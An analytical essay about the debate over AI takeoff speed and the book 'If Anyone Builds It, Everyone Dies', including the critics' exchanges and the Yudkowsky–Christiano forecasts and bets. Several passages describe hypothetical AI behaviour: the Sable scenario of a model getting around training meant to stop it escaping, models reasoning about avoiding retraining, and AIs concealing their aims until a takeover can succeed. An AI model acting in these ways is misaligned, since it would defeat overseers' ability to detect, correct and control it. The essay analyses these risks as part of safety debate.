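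In a comment on Harms's post, Clara Collier restated her objection without relying on FOOM. She doubts that an AI becomes able to take over the world at any fixed level of intelligence, since that also depends on how well everyone else can resist. Biologists had told her that the biological engineering in MIRI's stories would need many slow rounds of experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but cannot overthrow humanity alone. What happens in that range depends on how people respond, with help from their own AI. She claims only that gradual progress gives us a good chance, not that it makes us safe, whereas the book sets out to show that we have no chance.

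### Sable's night

Collier and other commenters also argued about whether the book's scenario contains a jump. In the story, a company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English. It works out that it wants new skills, that it can change itself to get them, and that it can get around the training meant to stop it from escaping. In Collier's reading, Sable wakes up with an ability and a desire that no earlier AI had.

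Another commenter saw only a difference of degree between Sable and earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that models were thinking about how to avoid retraining as far back as 2024, so Sable's thoughts are not new, and it succeeds because it is better at carrying them out. Three technical advances separate Sable from earlier models, and the commenter thought that about as many separated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from its first reasoning model, o1. He conceded, though, that the story was somewhat more abrupt than the most likely course of events. Bensinger says Yudkowsky and Soares based Sable's long run on the behaviour of o3, a later OpenAI model.

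Collier replied that if Sable does what earlier models did, only more effectively, Galvanic's researchers should have learned something from those models about containing it. The commenter answered that a safeguard can work on every earlier model and still fail on the first one that thinks in new concepts, and used a comparison from the book. An alarm that detects talk of gods throwing lightning bolts might still work when the speaker switches from English to Spanish, but it will miss someone who talks about electricity and air pressure.

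This shows how a safeguard might fail without any large jump in ability. But the authors say that Sable's "deep" abilities must eventually defeat the company's "shallow" tricks, and Collier objects that these adjectives assume the conclusion. She asks what a deep safeguard would look like and how anybody could recognise one. Without an answer, the story illustrates the authors' claim but is not evidence for it.

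### MacAskill's ladder

The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose criticism appears in the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks the authors skip the most important period, when AI is near the human level, by moving straight from today's models to strong superintelligence. While AI is near that level, people will be able to put huge amounts of AI labour into aligning the next generation, and they will learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

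He therefore replaces the question of whether humans can align a superintelligence with a series of smaller ones. Can humans align an AI slightly below AGI? Can humans and that AI together align an AGI? Can all of them align the next system? He also quotes Christiano, who in 2022 agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but argued that they can still learn something from experiments and failures before it.

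Each step on a ladder like this has to be reliable. If there are ten steps and each has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it is 90%. The odds improve if people can recover from failures on the early steps. If only the last three can be fatal, 95% per step gives an 86% chance of survival. But the odds get much worse if an AI on one of the lower steps is secretly misaligned, because its makers would then be relying on it to help align its successor. So the ladder depends on people being able to detect failures, as well as on the steps being small.

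Bensinger replied that a soft takeoff is better than a hard one only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. Paraphrasing a colleague at MIRI, he wrote that humans and AI below the superhuman level would make "basically none" of the progress needed if companies keep racing. Alignment researchers currently patch particular kinds of misbehaviour without understanding the causes. Doing better would take a new understanding of how intelligence works, and an AI clever enough to provide it would probably also be clever enough to notice that its aims differ from ours.

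He listed four things that might happen if people asked a slightly superhuman AI for help. It might admit that it is stumped, work against them because helping is not in its interest, confidently lead them to a wrong answer, or visibly get nowhere.

The list omits an AI that makes real discoveries without being able or inclined to take over, and this year's AI results in mathematics make that omission look serious. But mathematicians can check a proof, and nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an alignment method will work on a superintelligence. So AI may help much more with the parts of alignment research that have checkable answers than with the rest.

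Bensinger also doubts that companies would use the extra time well. Researchers spent years debating whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed computer, but companies then rushed to connect their strongest models to the internet.

MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people might do, including work done with AI's help and in time gained by slowing down, would not be enough. He put the risk of a takeover at 1% to 10%, but he considers the expected acceleration of AI progress the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do at the current rate.

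### A jump in ability or a jump in the cost of failure

Shlegeris set out the logic most clearly in his review of the book, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is sympathetic to a limited version of its thesis, that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. He sees two ways to argue from this version to the broader claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

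One option is to add that superintelligence will arrive in a world like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI hardly changes anything first (the steep takeoff). Shlegeris once thought Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing this way, and he made the same argument himself until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds.

The other way is to accept that the world may look very different by then, with powerful AI in use for years and researchers far more experienced, but argue that none of this changes the outcome. Shlegeris now thinks the authors mean this but say almost nothing to defend it.

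The book's conclusion therefore does not require a jump in ability. The claim that humanity gets one shot requires only that the consequences of failure suddenly become much worse, which can happen while ability rises smoothly. In Bensinger's example of the general, one extra soldier means that the ruler's mistake leads to the loss of the country instead of an embarrassing trial. But the further claim that humanity will almost certainly fail in its one shot needs more support. A steep takeoff would provide it, since nobody would have had relevant practice. Without a steep takeoff, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the practice will not be good enough.

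Their best argument for this is that an AI's behaviour may change at the point where failure becomes fatal, because an AI that conceals its aims will wait until it can win. After 1,000 tests without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only in situations like the ones in the tests. If the AI behaved well because it knew that it could not win, a million more tests would not show what it will do when it can. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity to take over, but the AI has to believe that the opportunity is real, and it would be hard to convince.

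This argument assumes that the AI has hidden aims and hides them well. One participant in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* called such scheming an assumption rather than a fact, and noted that near-certain doom requires every assumption in the argument to be well over 90% likely. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true. Shlegeris pressed Yudkowsky on whether people would have seen the crucial warning signs in weaker models if they had looked harder. A continuous takeoff produces many intermediate AIs, any of which might act too early and give itself away. Others in the discussion feared that developers who caught an AI scheming would end up training it to scheme more stealthily.

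Another participant compared AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold rubber seals in a booster failed to hold back hot gas. A seal either holds or it doesn't, so a gradual change in temperature had a sudden and fatal effect. But there had been warnings that could have prevented the disaster. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, and some had argued against launching in the cold.

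All this supports the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try, whatever the speed of takeoff, but not the claim that they will almost certainly fail. If takeoff is continuous, the book's case for near-certain failure depends on how well alignment methods carry over from one system and situation to another.

### How far alignment training generalises

Early safety training carried over poorly even between languages. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. According to a passage of the book that a commenter quoted to Collier, users could still get around this training in 2024 by asking in Portuguese.

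Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported more encouraging results from experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it acted when it faced dilemmas itself in fictional scenarios. Its misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero, even though advising someone is quite different from making the decision. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

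The same researchers also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. The models scored higher on the test but did no better on separate audits. As with self-driving cars, a developer who patches each fault as it appears can end up with excellent scores and a model that is no better aligned in general. So a continuous takeoff helps only if developers use the time to find methods that generalise, and a company in a hurry may prefer methods that quickly raise its scores.

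Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less hopeful. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Neither Lindsey's remark nor the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* show whether alignment carries over to superintelligence. During both training and testing, the models were too weak to overpower humanity, so the results leave open how an AI would behave once it could. They are evidence against the idea that alignment research can produce only superficial fixes, because some of the training changed behaviour in situations very unlike those used in training. They also give MIRI good reason to distrust a model that merely does well on its developer's tests.

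### High risk without a jump

Many people who reject the book's near certainty still think the danger is severe. Shlegeris considers it "pretty unclear" whether humanity will survive. Several of his reasons for hope depend on every company with dangerous AI taking competent precautions, and he is not confident that they will. He also thinks AI could take control without being wildly superintelligent, because people might hand power to weaker systems, on purpose or by accident.

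In a 2025 discussion of MIRI's arguments, one critic thought that three years with AI near the human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. A participant who expected such a period still put the chance of a takeover at around 35%. Another thought there was about a 60% chance that AIs would not generally scheme until somewhat after they had surpassed the best human experts at almost everything. That would leave time to hand alignment research over to trustworthy AI, but this participant saw only about a 35% chance that scheming would start that late and the handover would also go well.

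Even small steps can come too quickly. If the ten steps of MacAskill's ladder fit into one year, developers have about five weeks per step to find a fault, understand it, retrain the model and test it again. Christiano has always argued for continuous progress, yet he estimates the risk of takeover at about 50% if development goes at full speed.

People may also see the warnings and carry on. Harms thinks developers are already noticing a steady stream of warning signs, none alarming enough to make most of them change what they are doing. He and Collier both discuss *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI improves step by step and people have many chances to notice the danger before they lose control. Harms points out that competition between AI developers makes those chances harder to take. Collier agrees that people could fail in this way, but she thinks they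 would be able to succeed and would fail for ordinary human reasons.

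## What the two sides predicted and how it turned out

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for events in the next few years to which they would give clearly different odds. They settled on only one, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

### Why bets were hard to find

Yudkowsky expects business as usual until an abrupt takeoff, while Christiano expects growth to stay smooth through the takeoff. Both therefore forecast the next few years by extending current trends.

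Yudkowsky imagined how negotiating a bet with Christiano would go. He would point out that AI was taking less and less time to get from human level to well above it. Christiano would accept the trend and offer to bet that it would continue. Yudkowsky would object that his own view predicted this trend, while Christiano's should imply a constant time. Christiano would reply that anyone can extrapolate a trend, and they would end up with no bet.

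Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the conversation, suggested choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise above trend within two or three years. Although Yudkowsky expects occasional upward jumps when somebody finds an important new algorithm, he thought any particular benchmark would stay on trend for the time being, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks themselves. He considered people's own sense of how intelligent the systems were harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

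Timing was another obstacle. Yudkowsky told Christiano that a $50 billion training run would make the world look slightly more like Christiano's, and that a $10 trillion run, or salaries of $20 million for fairly good programmers, would make it look much more so. Christiano had not said when these things would happen, so he could win on them but never lose. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to name events that would make him worry that his own view was wrong.

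Christiano named several developments that would surprise him. One was AI that could run a factory for building factories but had hardly any effect on the economy. Another was AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. A third was a single clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing.

The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had already easily passed that last threshold. Christiano read the original paper as showing that it matched earlier translation systems with 10 to 100 times less computation. He said this surprised him and counted against his view, but he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. If teams of 10 or 20 people were still making hundredfold improvements as transformative AI approached, he would consider his view badly wrong.

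### Credit in hindsight

Christiano wanted to bet largely because of how Yudkowsky talked about the past. Yudkowsky had written that the sort of person persuaded by Christiano's essay is the sort who believed Hanson in 2008 and "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano thought this was nonsense. He argued that if people like him kept being surprised, Yudkowsky should be able to make better forecasts than theirs in advance. He offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology. He was also willing to accept that they disagreed about nothing observable before AGI, but in that case, he told Yudkowsky, "I just don't think you should claim credit".

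Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's side really had been surprised, judging by the language it used before AlphaGo, even if the progress looked smooth afterwards. He did not think this obliged him to have a bet to offer. He said Christiano could publish his own five-year forecast and earn credit if it came true, even if no one had bet against it.

Christiano has the stronger argument here. An event favours one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities, and people don't remember those probabilities reliably. Suppose Christiano gives each of many trends an 80% chance of continuing for another year, and Yudkowsky gives each 60%. One *bit* of credit doubles the odds in a forecaster's favour. Each trend that continues gives Christiano log₂(80/60), or about 0.4 bits, and each break gives Yudkowsky log₂(40/20), or one bit. If one trend in five breaks, Christiano gains about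 0.7 bits overall, even though people mainly remember the break.

This kind of scoring needs a stated probability, such as the 60%, and Yudkowsky seldom gave one. Christiano also gets no credit under it for trends he identified after the fact. He accepted this when he predicted that the history of Go programs would turn out to look smooth, saying he already knew enough of that history that he shouldn't get too much credit.

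### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems over two days. In November 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting a challenge to win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano first said 4%, but raised his figure to 8% after going through ten recent exams and noticing how often a contestant could win gold without solving the hardest problems. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem on an exam.

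Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He said a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He gave the second increase because a gold would suggest that takeoff depended on social facts and engineering effort, and not just on slow, smooth scaling.

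Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.3. Together with his 8% forecast for a gold, this implies that he thought a gold was about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely if it was not. A failure to win gold should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

Christiano was equally explicit about the limits of the bet. He had never worked on theorem proving, so the bet mainly tested his intuition about how hard the problems were for machines. He also had almost no past trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the field, so a sudden advance would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The result also would not test his forecasts of heavy investment, because theorem proving had little economic importance. He thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods.

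In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Christiano had used the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to post his conditions for conceding. He required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had completely solved enough problems. The AI could draft many proofs, but it had to choose one to submit. The market resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

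Christiano's 4% forecast did better. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest on the 2025 paper. A Google system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because problem 3 was combinatorial and problem 6 was algebra.

### How much the bet was worth

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky scored log₂(16/8), or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. If the bet were a perfect test of their views, a reader who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

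The bet was far from a perfect test of the two views. Christiano had suggested reweighting by a factor of two, but one commenter thought 1.05 was more reasonable because neither man had put much effort into his estimate. Christiano basically agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He was also uneasy about the bet because he believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability even higher than 16%, though he guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. If Christiano was right about the people working in deep learning, Yudkowsky won by agreeing with them, which anyone could have done without sharing his views on takeoff.

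The bet could also be expected to provide little evidence about which side was right. If 16% was exactly the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), so he would need about twenty independent bets like this one, on average, to gain one bit. Christiano wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets.

### Five moderate problems and a very hard one

The gold medals also showed less new ability than the headlines suggested, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth, which they failed to solve, at 50. AI had already solved harder problems. In 2024, Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved one that he rated 40, and in May 2025, Google's Deep Think model solved one from the US olympiad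 that he rated 30. The exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models were better than these earlier systems.

Epoch AI found a gain in reliability. The models had one submission per problem, and all five proofs were complete, though written in ordinary mathematical language, which a computer cannot check automatically. But their methods were mostly straightforward. On the first problem, the models needed paragraphs of algebra where a human can see the key step from a picture and explain it in one sentence.

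Christiano had expected a gold to happen roughly this way. In the discussion of his post, he wrote that an AI with four years of attempts would probably get at least one fairly easy exam, and that this accounted for most of the chance of a gold. The medals did not show a jump in ability, so they don't seem to justify much of the move from 30% to 50% that he had considered.

One detail does fit Yudkowsky's view. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's result came from a small team pursuing a research idea that few people had believed in, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by a secret. But Google got the same score on the same problems with a somewhat different approach, so the idea did not give OpenAI a lead.

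### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Until 2025, progress came in publicly visible steps. In early 2022, an OpenAI theorem prover solved two olympiad problems. In July 2024, Google's systems took longer than the contest allows but solved four of six problems, enough for a silver medal, and the gold medals followed a year later.

The next steps were much larger. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding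 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply it would move quickly. In mathematics, AI went from the level of a very gifted teenager to a proof that the best mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, and it did so in sixteen months. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. If the length of task that AI could handle had doubled every seven months, as METR found for mostly software tasks, 90 minutes would have grown to only about seven hours in those sixteen months.

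The comparison exaggerates the speed because it sets a typical performance against a best one. At the olympiad, the models solved five out of six problems with one submission each. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its 2026 model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and it made progress on about 9% of them. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. AI can now do some mathematics that no human has managed, but it still fails on most open problems.

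OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests how smooth progress could produce such a rapid change. Its models became transformative in mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8, and the groundbreaking results came at 0.76. That drop takes about three months at the 2026 rate, but would have taken almost two years at the earlier rate. A steady decline in loss can therefore take AI through the most valuable part of the human range in a few months.

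Both men can find support in this record. As Christiano would expect, AI won silver before gold and gold before it solved famous open problems, and several companies took part. But anyone who had used the time between silver and gold to predict what would come next would have been badly surprised. If AI's ability to do AI research improved in the same way, people would see it coming but might have only a year or so to respond.

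### The Riemann forecast

In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before large AI-driven economic growth would seem to fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. The proof came first, as world growth is still a little over 3% a year.

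Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 90%. Yudkowsky said he was mainly confident that the growth would not happen. He gave a proof before the end of the world a 65% chance if timelines were relatively long, and 40% if the end came within about five years. Christiano gave it one in three, so if the proof appeared, Yudkowsky would gain between a quarter of a bit and one bit over him.

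The next day, however, Christiano said a proof would be "not that surprising", though he gave no new probability. He thought 7% growth would come fairly close to the end, which left plenty of time for a proof first. Yudkowsky suspected the hypothesis might be unfairly easy for existing techniques that were still far from AGI. They never agreed on a bet, so Yudkowsky gets at most a little credit. He also can't simply add it to his credit for the olympiad, because someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics would probably have been wrong about both.

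### Predictions that remain open

In the discussion of the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky repeated three events that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- programmers of an ordinary professional standard earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends
- somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model

Christiano accepted only the second as a good test. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after humanity had already faced the risk from misaligned AI. He instead offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10% in each. Four years at exactly 10% would raise output by 46%, well short of a doubling. Yudkowsky would win if the end looked too close to leave time for four such years, which Christiano admitted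 was an unsatisfying way to settle a bet.

Yudkowsky also predicted that bigger networks would not be enough to reach AGI, and that it would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. Reasoning models might count as one, but his standard is high enough to exclude the transformer. His example of a big insight was how to train networks with many layers without the training signal exploding or dying out. Christiano thought this was an accumulation of small insights by different people, so the two are unlikely to agree on whether a later advance counts as a big insight.

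Christiano's forecast that individual ideas would bring smaller and smaller gains is also unresolved. To test it, someone would have to compare a new method with the best existing one, using the same amount of computing power, on a problem that many people were already trying to solve. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish such comparisons for their most expensive models.

Yudkowsky also made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Under the terms given in Econlib (2017), Caplan pays $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If the world survives, this amounts to a thirteen-year loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% interest above inflation. The bet is about timelines and doom, not takeoff speed, since Yudkowsky would win even if AI ended the world gradually over ten years.
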